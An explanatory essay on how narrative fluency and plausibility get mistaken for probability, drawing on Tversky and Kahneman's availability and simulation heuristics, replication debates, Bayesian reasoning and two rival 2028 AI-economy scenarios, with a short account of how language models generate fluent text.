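# Narrative fluency as evidence of probability, in human judgment and in language models

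## Fluency, plausibility and probability

Narrative fluency is the ease with which someone can produce or follow a coherent story that leads to an event. People often take that ease as a sign that the event is likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described two versions of this habit. In the availability heuristic, people judge how likely an event is by how easily instances of it come to mind, and in the simulation heuristic, by how easily they can imagine a path to it. These shortcuts often work but sometimes mislead badly. Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, have made the subject more pressing because they can write a readable story leading to almost any outcome.

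### Two stories about June 2028

In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah published an essay written as a memo from June 2028. *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the scenario. Companies replace office staff with AI, and profits rise. The laid-off workers stop spending, and since white-collar workers account for roughly 75% of discretionary spending in the United States, sales fall. Companies protect their margins by buying more AI and laying off more people, which reduces spending again. Borrowers with excellent credit records then struggle to pay their mortgages, and software firms default on their loans. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, has fallen 38% from its peak.

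*The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* (Bloch, 2026) is a companion piece set in the same month and starting from the same technology. Its subtitle is "Same premise, same rigor, opposite conclusion." Here too AI reduces software companies' revenue and puts office workers out of work. But the savings reach households as lower prices, worth $4,000 to $7,000 a year to a typical family, and starting a business becomes so cheap that many of the people who lost their jobs start one. Unemployment peaks at 5.8% in February 2027 and then falls to 3.1%, with the S&P 500 above 12,000.

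Unemployment in June 2028 cannot be both 10.2% and 3.1%, so at least one of these stories is false. Yet both read well, and Bloch grants that the gloomy one is "internally consistent" and that the steps in its chain of defaults are "individually plausible". Each story shows at least that a competent writer could get from the present to its ending without an obvious contradiction. This is a reason not to call the ending impossible, but it doesn't establish how likely the ending is.

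Citrini's preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction", and Bloch uses the same words. A scenario is a story about the future built for planning or forecasting. Many readers reacted more strongly than that label would suggest. The post that launched the Citrini essay drew 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026), and Literary Hub ran the headline *This week, the stock market lost $200 billion over a short story*. The essay was probably one cause among several, since investors were already nervous about software firms. Fortune (2026) called it "financial fiction" and reported a rebuttal from the trading firm Citadel Securities, which set current economic data against the story. Four months later, in *Macro Memo*, Citrini (2026) described itself as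 "medium-term bullish on the US economy". That does not contradict the essay, but it shows that a firm's scenario can differ widely from its forecast.

### Producing, following and hanging together

Psychologists mostly use "fluency" for a feeling. *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making* (Unkelbach and Greifeneder, 2013) defines it as the experienced ease of mental processes, whether perceiving something, retrieving it from memory or generating it. Applied to stories, the word can mean that a story was easy to produce, that it is easy to follow, or that its parts fit together. These three meanings are easy to confuse, but they depend on different things.

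In research on reasoning, *answer fluency* is the ease with which a person generates an answer. *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* links it to how right the answer then feels. The ease of producing a story depends on what the teller knows and has practised. An economist who has studied a dozen recessions can easily tell a story about another one, whether or not one is coming.

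Ease of following is something the reader or listener experiences, and it depends on wording, layout and familiarity as well as content. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* gives the example of students leaving an exam. Those who found it easy expect a good mark, and they are right often enough to keep trusting the feeling, though they are sometimes quite wrong. The feeling also depends on what else the reader has just read. In an experiment that Unkelbach and Greifeneder describe, people judged whether statements were true, having seen some of them before. They rated the familiar statements as truer than the new ones when a single list mixed the two, but not when each list held only one kind.

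Coherence, or how well a story hangs together, is a property of the story itself. The communication scholar Walter Fisher held that people ask two questions about any story, which *Storytelling*, a textbook chapter, gives as whether it "hangs together" and whether it "rings true". A police officer who makes a suspect repeat an account several times is checking whether it hangs together. Fisher called this quality "narrative probability", but it has little to do with probability in the ordinary sense, since even a film about a talking raccoon in outer space can have plenty of it.

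Each of these can occur without the others. A long contract may be coherent but hard to read, while a swindler's patter is easy to follow but may contradict what the same swindler said yesterday. GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, easily wrote grammatical sentences, yet *Fabula Entropy Indexing* (2021) still lists coherence as one of the difficulties of generating stories. All three are also distinct from truth. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), researchers had a language model compare texts for fluency and told it to ignore accuracy: "A factually wrong sentence can still be fluent if it reads smoothly."

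Below, narrative fluency means how easily a person or language model can produce a coherent story leading to an event, or how easily an audience can follow one. A sequence of events must be coherent to count as a story.

### Plausible and probable

A story's plausibility is how well it fits what we already take to be normal or possible. Connell and Keane (2006) built a model of how people judge it, on the idea that a highly plausible scenario fits prior knowledge well. Language researchers usually measure plausibility by asking people to rate it. In an example from *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), "using a fork" is more plausible than "eating a fork", and people can judge this without knowing how often either happens.

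Probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely an event is, and a plausible event can have a low probability. Suppose someone rolls a fair die four times and reports the numbers 1, 4, 3, 6. The report is plausible because nothing in it contradicts what we know about dice. But each roll has six possible results, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 possible sequences, and the chance of getting exactly this one is 1 in 1,296.

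The same goes for 2, 5, 5, 1 and for 6, 3, 1, 4. A listener would accept almost any of the 1,296 sequences, and any number of them can be plausible at once. But their probabilities must add up to exactly 1, because exactly one of the sequences will happen. If someone gave each sequence even a 1 in 100 chance, the probabilities would add up to nearly 13.

Equally probable events can also differ in plausibility. The sequence 6, 6, 6, 6 strikes most people as less plausible than 1, 4, 3, 6, though a fair die produces both equally often. A listener may have reason to suspect a loaded die, but that is a judgment about whether the die is fair. In everyday speech, "plausible" often means only "I can't rule it out", which could describe a probability of one in five or one in five thousand.

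The same is true of June 2028, though the outcomes are less tidy. Unemployment might be 3.1%, 3.9%, 4.6%, 7% or 10.2%, and it could reach each figure by many routes. A writer who knows some economics could make most of these outcomes plausible, but their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The economist Anil Kashyap, quoted in the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, found "just too many scenarios to quantify this". Kashyap also doubted that large organisations could change as fast as the Citrini story requires. That is an objection to the story's plausibility, and the first objection would stand even if every company changed at a believable speed.

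Plausibility is useful for ruling out bad stories but much less useful for choosing among those that remain. *A Twice-Told Tale* (Rideout, 2013) begins with a remark by the legal scholar Bernard Jackson that the plausibility of stories has little to do with whether they are true. Taken literally, that goes too far, because a story in which people eat forks is very probably false. But the paper also examines *Scott v. Harris*, a 2007 case in which the United States Supreme Court considered a police car chase recorded on video. Eight justices saw a Hollywood-style chase "of the most frightening sort". Justice John Paul Stevens, the only dissenter, watched the same recording and described a much less dangerous drive. Both accounts were plausible enough for Supreme Court justices to endorse.

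### Evidence and base rates

Choosing among the remaining stories requires evidence. An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The *likelihood ratio*, the first probability divided by the second, measures how strong the evidence is. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 does neither, however striking the observation is.

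How far the evidence should move someone follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true against the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 50 is the same as odds of 1 to 49. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

An inspector tests village wells for contamination in a region where 1 well in 50 is contaminated. The test strip turns blue in 90% of contaminated wells and 10% of clean ones, so the likelihood ratio of a blue strip is 90% ÷ 10% = 9. When the strip turns blue at a well, the odds that the well is contaminated rise from 1:49 to 9:49, which is a probability of 9 in 58, or about 16%. Counting wells gives the same answer. Among 5,000 wells, 100 are contaminated, and 90 of those turn the strip blue. Of the 4,900 clean wells, 490 do too. So 90 of the 580 blue strips come from contaminated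 wells.

The blue strip is good evidence of contamination, but the well is still probably clean. If the strip also turned blue in 90% of clean wells, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the inspector would learn nothing from it. The strength of the evidence depends partly on how often the observation occurs when the claim is false. For a story, that means asking how easily someone could have told it if it were false.

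The figure of 1 in 50 is a *base rate*, which is how often events of a kind happen, before anyone knows anything about the particular case. Since the monthly American figures began in 1948, unemployment has reached 10% in only three episodes, in 1982–83, 2009 and 2020. It was last as low as 3.1% in 1953. Both memos' endings are therefore unusual, and someone who knew only this history would put most of the probability on rates in between. The rate for November 2026 was 4.0%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), and with nineteen months to go, either ending is still possible.

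A weakness of base rates is that someone must decide what kind of event this is. The history of earlier technologies applies less if AI is something new, and the Citrini story depends on that. In a comment quoted by Axios, Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, assumes by default that a new shock will not be radically different from all earlier ones. This argument about the base rate doesn't depend on either memo.

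### How a language model writes

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In the first stage of training, developers run enormous quantities of text through it and adjust the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the *token* (a word or piece of a word) that came next. To write, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the program draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "She poured some milk into her", a model might give "coffee" 40%, "tea" 25% and "glass" 10%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. If the program draws "tea", the model computes the next probabilities from the text with "tea" added. *Fabula Entropy Indexing* describes stories generated this way from an opening passage.

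After this first stage, a model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of good replies to requests. They also have people or other models judge its replies, then adjust its parameters to make the better-rated kind more probable. For mathematics and computer code, an automatic check can often do the judging. The assistant still writes token by token, but the probabilities now favour a helpful reply. On request, it will write a memo from a ruined 2028 as quickly as one from a prosperous 2028.

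Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková (2026) point out in *Glitter*, which is about administrative prose, that some texts are highly predictable to language models but incomprehensible to people. Assistants usually write smoothly, though, and readers seem to have trouble looking past that. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), 81 people rated fluent falsehoods and true statements with nothing to signal which were which. The falsehoods did at least as well as the true statements, averaging 6.28 against 5.78, a gap that chance could easily produce. The study is too small to establish that readers never tell the difference.

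## Availability and simulation: judging by what comes easily to mind

Someone who wonders whether two friends will divorce usually has no figure to calculate from, unlike an inspector who knows that 1 well in 50 is contaminated. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people without such a figure often judge by how easily they can recall similar couples who divorced, or construct a story that ends in this couple's divorce. Most experiments since then have studied recall rather than story construction.

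### Letters and famous names

Tversky and Kahneman thought it generally reasonable to judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind. Frequent events are usually easier to recall or imagine than rare ones, so they called ease an "ecologically valid clue" to frequency. People can also judge ease accurately. In one experiment, students looked at nine letters and had seven seconds to guess how many words they could make from them in two minutes. Across sixteen sets of letters, the correlation between the average guess and the average number of words students produced was 0.96, out of a maximum of 1.

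Judging frequency by what comes easily to mind can mislead people when something other than frequency makes cases easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of the consonants K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Words that begin with K (king, kettle, kitchen) are easier to list than words with K in third place (ask, baker, like). Yet in a typical text K is the third letter about twice as often as the first, and the other four consonants are also more common in third place. Of the 152 people, 105 chose the first position for most of the letters, and the median estimate for every letter was that it came first twice as often as third. In another version of the experiment, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

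A second experiment used recorded lists of 39 names. One list had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, and others had famous men and less famous women. Some listeners wrote down the names they remembered, on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names but only 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 listeners judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

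Recall can also supply the wrong frequency. Tversky and Kahneman imagined a clinician who wonders whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide. The clinician recalls past patients who did, but not the depressed patients who quietly recovered. Nearly all the patients who come to mind were depressed, so the clinician concludes that the danger is high. But the clinician needs the proportion of depressed patients who attempt suicide, which is much smaller than the proportion of suicidal patients who were depressed.

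Almost anyone who tries the K question feels pulled towards the wrong answer, which makes the availability explanation persuasive. Keren and Teigen (2004), in *Yet Another Look at the Heuristics and Biases Approach*, find this ironic, because readers accept the explanation partly by judging from ease of simulation: they can easily imagine answering that way themselves.

The result itself has been replicated. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated ten psychological studies with students at 20 institutions in the United States and Canada and with an online sample. According to FORRT's *Availability*, the entry for Tversky and Kahneman's paper in a catalogue of replications, about 2,900 people answered the letter question, and on average they again favoured the first position. The effect was medium-sized, half a standard deviation.

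The availability explanation is less secure. In *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) repeat Lopes and Oden's objection that the five consonants were unrepresentative. Twelve of the 20 English consonants are more common in first place than in third, but the five that Tversky and Kahneman picked are not. Someone who knew only that most consonants are more common in first place would give the same wrong answer about K without recalling any words.

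Sedlmeier and colleagues then ran their own studies in German, comparing first place with second for 13 letters, including vowels. They first measured ease by giving students ten seconds to write down as many words as they could with a given letter in a given place. For every letter, words that began with it came at least as easily as words that had it in second place, even for C, which in German is in second place about nine times out of ten. So if people judged by ease, they should have said that nearly every letter is more common in first place. Instead, when hundreds of other students estimated the proportions, their estimates rose and fell with the real ones, although low proportions came out too high and high ones too low.

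These studies used another language and another pair of letter positions, so they do not overturn the English result. But they suggest that people have a rough sense of how common letters are, and that this often affects their judgments more than how easily words come to mind.

### Does the feeling of ease matter?

The names experiment leaves open how listeners judged whether a list had more women or more men. They recalled almost 50% more of the famous names than of the others. When they said that a list had more women, they may have relied on a feeling that women's names came easily, or they may simply have noticed that most of the names they remembered were women's. The second possibility is less interesting, because every judgment depends on what comes to mind.

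Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, which appeared in a journal the following year, found a way to make the two explanations predict opposite results. They asked 40 students to describe either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or else 6 or 12 on which they had behaved unassertively. Most people can think of eight or nine such occasions without trouble, but find it very hard to get past ten. The students then rated their own assertiveness. Those who had described 12 assertive acts had more evidence of being assertive, but they had also struggled to find it. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, were:

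| Occasions described | 6 examples | 12 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Unassertive | 5.2 | 6.2 |

Students who had found 12 examples of assertiveness rated themselves as less assertive than those who had found 6. They seem to have reasoned that if examples were so hard to find, they couldn't be very assertive.

With so few students, the pattern fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant in a second experiment with 158 students. In that experiment, Schwarz and colleagues also checked whether people who had to find 12 examples had run out of good ones. Two judges rated the last two examples that some of the students gave, and those from the longer lists were at least as strong as those from the shorter lists.

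In a third experiment, 78 students did the same task while listening to meditation music. The experimenters told some that the music helped people recall assertive behaviour, and others that it helped them recall unassertive behaviour. Some students could therefore explain how easy or hard the task felt by the music, and so had a reason to ignore that feeling. Among those students the pattern reversed, and they rated themselves as more assertive after 12 assertive examples than after 6 (4.8 against 3.9 on a 9-point scale), as if they were now going by the number of examples.

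Other researchers used the method on judgments closer to probability. In *The availability heuristic revisited*, 28 students listed words with a particular letter and estimated how common such words were. Their estimates were lowest when they believed the paper they wrote on made the words easier to think of, and highest when they believed it made this harder. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* describes a study by Rothman and Schwarz in which people recalled three or eight things they did that raised their risk of heart disease. Those with no family history of the disease felt less at risk after recalling eight than after recalling three.

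If people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it, asking a forecaster for ten ways a recession could start might make a recession seem less likely, because the last few would be hard to think of. If people judge by the content of what they imagine, the same request should make a recession seem more likely.

There is now serious doubt about whether ease works like this. In *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined 582 results from 263 studies that compared recalling a few examples with recalling many. They found a medium-sized effect on average. In studies that also asked people how easy the task felt, that feeling accounted for only a third to a half of the effect. They also found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that find none. Correcting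 for it reduced the effect by up to a third.

Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a post on a blog about the reliability of psychological research, is much more sceptical. Its re-analysis of the same data gives large studies more weight than small ones, and the corrected effect is almost exactly zero. Seven results from samples of fewer than ten people had pulled up the original estimate. A new collection of published studies led to the same conclusion. Of its 128 tests, 83% had succeeded, but the spread of the results suggested that only about 8% would have done so if researchers had reported every test they ran. Replication Index also describes a project that repeated 12 experiments with a large sample of the American public. All of them replicated except the assertiveness experiment, which had 1,323 participants.

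Methods of correcting for publication bias are imperfect too. Weingarten and Hutchinson warn that the method behind the near-zero estimates tends to underestimate effects. A few findings also look stronger than the rest. In one set of studies, people thought a shop was cheaper after recalling a few of its low-priced products than after recalling many. Replication Index suggests that ease of recall may matter more when people have little other information, as with an unfamiliar shop, and less when they judge their own character, which they know well. People judging an unprecedented event also have little other information, but the suggestion comes from too few studies to rely on.

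These doubts concern the feeling of ease. People still gave wrong answers about letters and names, but those answers could have come from what they were able to recall, without any feeling of ease.

### Running a model of the situation

People can't recall an event that has never happened, so they have to imagine it. In *The Simulation Heuristic*, a short report for the US Office of Naval Research, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) wrote that psychologists had neglected this kind of thinking, and they sketched how it might work. They republished it as a book chapter, *The simulation heuristic* (1982). Keren and Teigen quote the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who had already called it a fallacy to believe that whatever we can conceive most easily is most likely to be true.

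In Kahneman and Tversky's account, a person has a rough model of the situation, including what the people in it want and what usually leads to what. The person sets the starting conditions, either as they are now or with something changed, and runs the model. The ending may be open, as when we wonder how two friends who have never met will get on. Or the person may fix an ending and look for a path to it, as in Kahneman and Tversky's example of whether the United States would send troops to secure the oilfields of Saudi Arabia within ten years. The person then judges how strongly the real situation tends towards that ending by how easily the model reached it.

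They compared this to a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs a model many times with random inputs. Suppose a bus company wants to know how often passengers will miss a connection. A programmer writes a model of the route that picks each bus's delay at random from past records, and runs it 10,000 times. If passengers miss the connection in 1,200 of the runs, the estimated probability is 12%.

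The comparison also shows how mental simulation can mislead. The computer picks long delays as often as they really occur, whereas a person imagines whichever delays come to mind. The programmer also counts all the runs. A programmer who stopped at the first run that ended in a missed connection would learn only that passengers can miss it, and someone who fixes an ending and looks for a path to it is close to that position. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people do more than find one path, because a simulation gives them a sense of how easily the model could reach each outcome. That sense is a good guide to probability if the steps that are easy to imagine are also the steps that usually happen.

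More recent work has kept the basic idea. *The Bayesian Sampler*, for instance, treats judgment by availability as drawing samples in the mind, so anything that makes some samples easier to draw shifts the judgment.

### Which changes come easily

To find out which steps are easy to imagine, Kahneman and Tversky studied how people mentally undo something that has already happened. In one question, Mr. Crane and Mr. Tees share a limousine to the airport for different flights scheduled to leave at the same time. They get stuck in traffic and arrive 30 minutes late. Mr. Crane learns that his flight left on time, while Mr. Tees learns that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Of the students who answered, 96% said Mr. Tees would be more upset.

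Yet the two men are in the same position, since both expected to miss their flights and both did. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that Mr. Tees can imagine arriving five minutes earlier more easily than Mr. Crane can imagine saving half an hour.

Their main study used a story about a fatal car accident. Mr. Jones brakes at an amber light that he could have driven through. When the light changes he sets off, and a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hits his car and kills him. Two groups of about sixty students read slightly different versions. In one, Mr. Jones had left work at his normal time but taken an unusual route home, along the shore. In the other, he had taken his normal route but left early. His family kept beginning a sentence with "If only...", and the students completed it.

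In the version with the unusual route, 33 students changed the route and 2 changed the time he left. In the version with the early departure, 16 changed the time and 8 changed the route. Kahneman and Tversky describe these changes with terms from cross-country skiing. A *downhill* change removes something surprising from a story or otherwise makes it more coherent. An *uphill* change adds something unlikely. A *horizontal* change replaces one arbitrary detail with another that is equally likely. Most students made downhill changes, few made uphill ones, and none made horizontal ones.

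None of the students wrote that Mr. Jones would have lived if he had reached the crossing two or three seconds earlier, though this is true. They did not change the least probable part of the story, which was that two vehicles met at that spot at that moment. How easily people could undo a part of the story did not match how improbable that part was.

The point of view also mattered. In another version, the teenager was named Tom and had grabbed the car keys from a table after a quarrel with his father. Of the students who answered as Tom's relatives, 68% removed him from the scene, mostly by changing what happened to the keys. Only 28% of those who answered as Mr. Jones's relatives mentioned Tom, even though he had caused the crash. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people tend to change whatever the story makes them focus on.

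These studies are good evidence about which changes people find natural, though Kahneman and Tversky called them preliminary. None of the students estimated a probability, so the experiments did not test the theory's further claim that people judge the probability of future events in the same way. Critics whom Keren and Teigen cite also complain that heuristics like this one are too vague to test easily. A researcher cannot tell in advance from the word "simulation" which events will be easy to simulate.

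### Long chains and weak links

Kahneman and Tversky applied the idea to scenarios. They suggested that a good scenario gets from the present to its ending through a series of events that run mostly downhill, with no serious climb. They also suggested, from informal observation, that a scenario's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on the number of links. Adding links can even make the ending seem more probable when it isn't obvious how one event could lead to another.

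But a scenario's probability depends heavily on the number of links. Suppose that a company's plan to open a factory abroad has twenty steps, and that each has a 97% chance of going well if all the earlier ones have. A manager who checks the steps one at a time will find nothing to worry about, but the chance that they all go well is 0.97^20, or about 54%. With five steps it would be 86%, and with forty it would be 30%. Someone who judged by the weakest link would give the same answer in all three cases.

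Kahneman and Tversky therefore thought mental simulation would make planners too optimistic. At any point in a plan, it is sensible to expect the next step to work. When a plan fails, the cause is usually an unlikely event (an uphill change) that the planners did not imagine.

The Citrini memo about June 2028 also describes a chain of events, which could be very improbable as a whole even if each step is plausible. But unemployment could reach 10.2% in some other way, so that outcome is not necessarily improbable just because the memo's path to it is.

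### One good path or many poor ones

Kahneman and Tversky expected people to overestimate the probability of events that have one plausible scenario, and to underestimate that of events that can happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose a hospital could lose power this year in thirty unrelated ways, such as a contractor cutting a cable or a flood reaching the generators, each with a probability of 1%. There is also a 10% probability that its nurses will go on strike, which could happen only through a pay dispute. The strike makes a good story, while each route to a power cut sounds far-fetched, even though the overall probability of a power cut is about 26%.

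The chance that none of the thirty things happens is 0.99 multiplied by itself thirty times, or about 74%. So the hospital has a 26% chance of losing power, more than twice the chance of a strike. This assumes that the routes are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the chance of the others. If they all resulted from the same neglected maintenance and always happened together, the total would be only 1%. If no two of them could happen in the same year, it would be 30%.

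The factory plan has the same structure. It can succeed in only one way but can fail at any of twenty steps. Each of these failures has a probability of 3% or less, but together they add up to 46%.

Kahneman and Tversky offered this bias as a hypothesis and wrote that "research is lacking in this area", but they already had a result that pointed the same way. In the 1973 paper, they had shown people a grid of six rows, each with five X's and one O. A path runs from top to bottom through one symbol in each row. Of the 73 people asked, 54 judged that paths of six X's outnumber paths with five X's and one O. In fact there are 15,625 of the first type and 18,750 of the second, because the single O can come from any of the six rows. An X is the easier choice in every row, so the path that comes to mind is all X's.

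Another group answered the same question framed as a card problem, in which six players were dealt cards and five-sixths of the cards were marked X. This time 71 of 82 people correctly thought that five X's and one O was the more common result. The earlier error seems to come from tracing out individual paths, which is close to what someone does when constructing a story.

Later evidence comes from research on the *alternative-outcomes effect*. According to Keren and Teigen, Windschitl and Wells suggested in 1998 that people often compare an outcome with its strongest rival and pay little attention to the rest. Suppose you hold 30 of the 100 tickets in a raffle. Your chance of winning is 30% whether one other person holds the remaining 70 or seven people hold 10 each, but people who compare themselves with the strongest rival will feel more confident in the second case. They underrate the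 chance that somebody else wins when that can happen in many individually unlikely ways. This fits the prediction well, although it concerns listed rivals rather than scenarios people make up themselves.

Kahneman and Tversky also predicted a bias towards dramatic turning points. A scenario can't include everything, so they expected people to build it around events that are hard to predict and that change what comes next. For example, a scenario in which a company fails would be more likely to feature a scandal than a loss of 2% of its customers every quarter, even though that loss would leave the company with fewer than half its customers after ten years. If so, people will overestimate the probability of outcomes caused by sudden events and underestimate the probability of outcomes that develop gradually.

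Keren and Teigen report that people overestimate dramatic and heavily publicised dangers, such as terrorism and plane crashes, and underestimate less spectacular ones, such as diabetes and smoking. This may be because sudden disasters are easier to imagine. But plane crashes also stay in the news for days, so people may simply be remembering more of them, which would be availability in its original sense. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare how likely people judge a sudden route and a gradual route to the same outcome, with both routes equally common and equally well publicised.

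## What imagining, explaining and vivid telling do to estimates

The students in Kahneman and Tversky's study rewrote the story of a fatal car crash but did not estimate a probability. Other psychologists did ask for estimates, usually after having people briefly imagine or explain an event. Doing so gave people no new information about the event, but it should still raise their estimates if they judge an event's probability by how easily they can construct a path to it.

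### Imagining and explaining an outcome

In an early experiment of this kind, published in 1977, Lee Ross and three colleagues had participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and explain why a patient might later do something particular, such as commit suicide or contribute to the Peace Corps, an American volunteer service. The participants knew the event was hypothetical, but according to *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995), they still came to believe that the patient was more likely to do it.

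*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) tested whether imagining an event, without explaining it, makes people think it more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Students who imagined a Carter victory gave Carter a better chance of winning than students who imagined a Ford victory did. Some students also had to explain the victory, but their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious postseason match. Their predictions of how many games the team would win and lose did not change, as they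 should have if the students now expected a better team.

In Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), people who imagined being arrested for a crime or winning a contest came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them, as Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) recount in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*. In a field study, homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television, then a new service, were more likely to ask for a free trial week and eventually to subscribe than those who received information about it. This is evidence about real behaviour rather than probability judgments, since imagining the service may simply have made the homeowners want it more.

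The cable study also doesn't show whether imagining made the difference or whether the scenario worked because it was about the homeowners themselves. Thomas, Hannula and Loftus (2007), in *How Self-Relevant Imagination Affects Memory for Behaviour*, tested the two separately with students who regularly drank caffeinated soft drinks. Students who imagined scenarios about themselves cutting down later reported drinking 5.4 a week, down from 11.1. Students who only read such scenarios reported a drop from 10.0 to 7.0. So the personal content had an effect, and imagining seems to have added to it.

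But these were the students' own reports, and imagining also seems to have changed what they remembered. When asked to recall their original answers, those who had imagined cutting down remembered saying 4.9 on average, less than half of what they had actually said. Those who had only read the scenarios remembered 10.2, almost exactly right. Psychologists call a related effect *imagination inflation*. In the studies that *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* reviews, people rate how likely it is that something happened to them as children, such as getting stuck in a tree, and may rate it as more likely after imagining it.

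Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed the experiments on imagining and explaining outcomes and proposed a reason why both make people more confident in those outcomes. To explain an outcome, a person has to temporarily assume that it is true and see how well it would account for the facts. People don't do the same for rival outcomes, so the facts seem to fit the explained outcome unusually well.

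In one of Hirt and Markman's experiments, 307 students were given the test answers of two firefighters, one successful and one not. Each firefighter had chosen two risky and two cautious actions, so the answers showed no relationship between taking risks and success. Students who explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters estimated the correlation at 0.65, and those who explained why risk-takers might make worse ones estimated it at −0.17. Students who explained nothing estimated it at 0.32.

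### How far a probability moves

Few of these experiments asked for a probability as a percentage. Hirt and Markman did so in another experiment, run in May and June 1993 with 115 people who considered themselves knowledgeable about baseball. Everyone read reports on the seven teams in one major-league division. Those who then wrote down reasons why the Montreal Expos might finish first gave the team a 69% chance on average, while those who had explained nothing gave it 46%.

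That is a change in odds from 46:54 to 69:31. It would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 to justify that change, but the people who wrote the explanations had read the same reports as everyone else.

A shift of 23 percentage points is large and probably not typical. Among the people who explained an Expos victory, those who scored higher on a baseball quiz gave lower estimates (a correlation of −0.41), so the task moved knowledgeable people less. The outcome of a seven-team race is also quite uncertain in the first half of a season. Someone who already thinks an outcome is 98% likely can barely raise their estimate, and someone with good base rates has a reason not to change theirs. But the effect can last. Craig Anderson found in 1983 that people were still more confident in a theory a week after explaining why it might be true.

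### Explaining a second outcome

Other participants in the baseball experiment explained an Expos victory and then a victory by a different team. The average probabilities they gave the Expos were:

| What people explained | Chance that the Expos finish first |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| Expos | 69% |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then a team they chose | 45% |
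| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64% |

Also explaining a second team's victory removed most or all of the effect if that team had a realistic chance of winning. But explaining a Marlins victory hardly changed the estimate for the Expos. The Marlins were in their first season, and people who had explained nothing expected them to finish last or close to it.

Hirt and Markman argue that a believable second story makes people realise that the outcome is hard to predict, and that they then think about further outcomes without being asked. The participants' predicted rankings support this. People who also explained a victory by the Cardinals or the Cubs ranked the Philadelphia Phillies higher, at about second on average, compared with third among people who had explained only the Expos. They didn't rank the Cardinals or the Cubs higher. The Phillies were leading the division at the time and went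 on to win it. The instructions had not singled out the Phillies, so it is less likely that the participants were just giving the answers the experimenters seemed to want.

Explaining a second outcome can keep the first explanation from shifting predictions, even when both outcomes have the same winner. In an experiment with 548 students and two imaginary high school football teams, some students explained both a narrow win and a convincing win by the same team. Their memories were biased towards facts that favoured that team, as were those of students who explained only the convincing win. But the predictions of students who explained both wins were no different from those of students who had explained nothing. So people don't simply judge by the facts they remember.

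Telling people to be fair seems to help less than asking them to consider the opposite outcome. Hirt and Markman describe a 1984 experiment in which Charles Lord and two colleagues warned participants about bias and told them to be unbiased. This had no effect, whereas asking them to consider the opposite reduced bias. In a later experiment, though, people became less biased when they expected to have to justify their judgments to others.

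Considering alternatives brings people back to the estimate they would have given without explaining anything, but that estimate may also be wrong. Participants who gave the Expos 46% ranked the Phillies slightly ahead of them. If they also gave the Phillies 46%, only 8% would be left for the other five teams, four of which they thought had a reasonable chance. Hirt and Markman did not ask for the other teams' probabilities, so it is unknown whether the estimates would have added up to 100%. Forecasters could check their own estimates by writing down a probability for every outcome and adding them up, which takes a minute and does not depend on how good the stories are.

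### Repeating a story, and struggling with one

Anderson also found that the more often people imagined doing something, such as giving blood, the more likely they thought they were to do it. Anderson attributed this to ease of imagining but did not measure that ease. Szpunar and Schacter (2013) measured it in *Get Real*, with 30 students in Boston. Each student listed familiar people, places and objects, which the researchers combined at random. The student then had 12.5 seconds to imagine, for example, an upsetting encounter with a friend at a baseball ground, involving a phone, within the next five years. The students imagined other encounters as pleasant or neutral.

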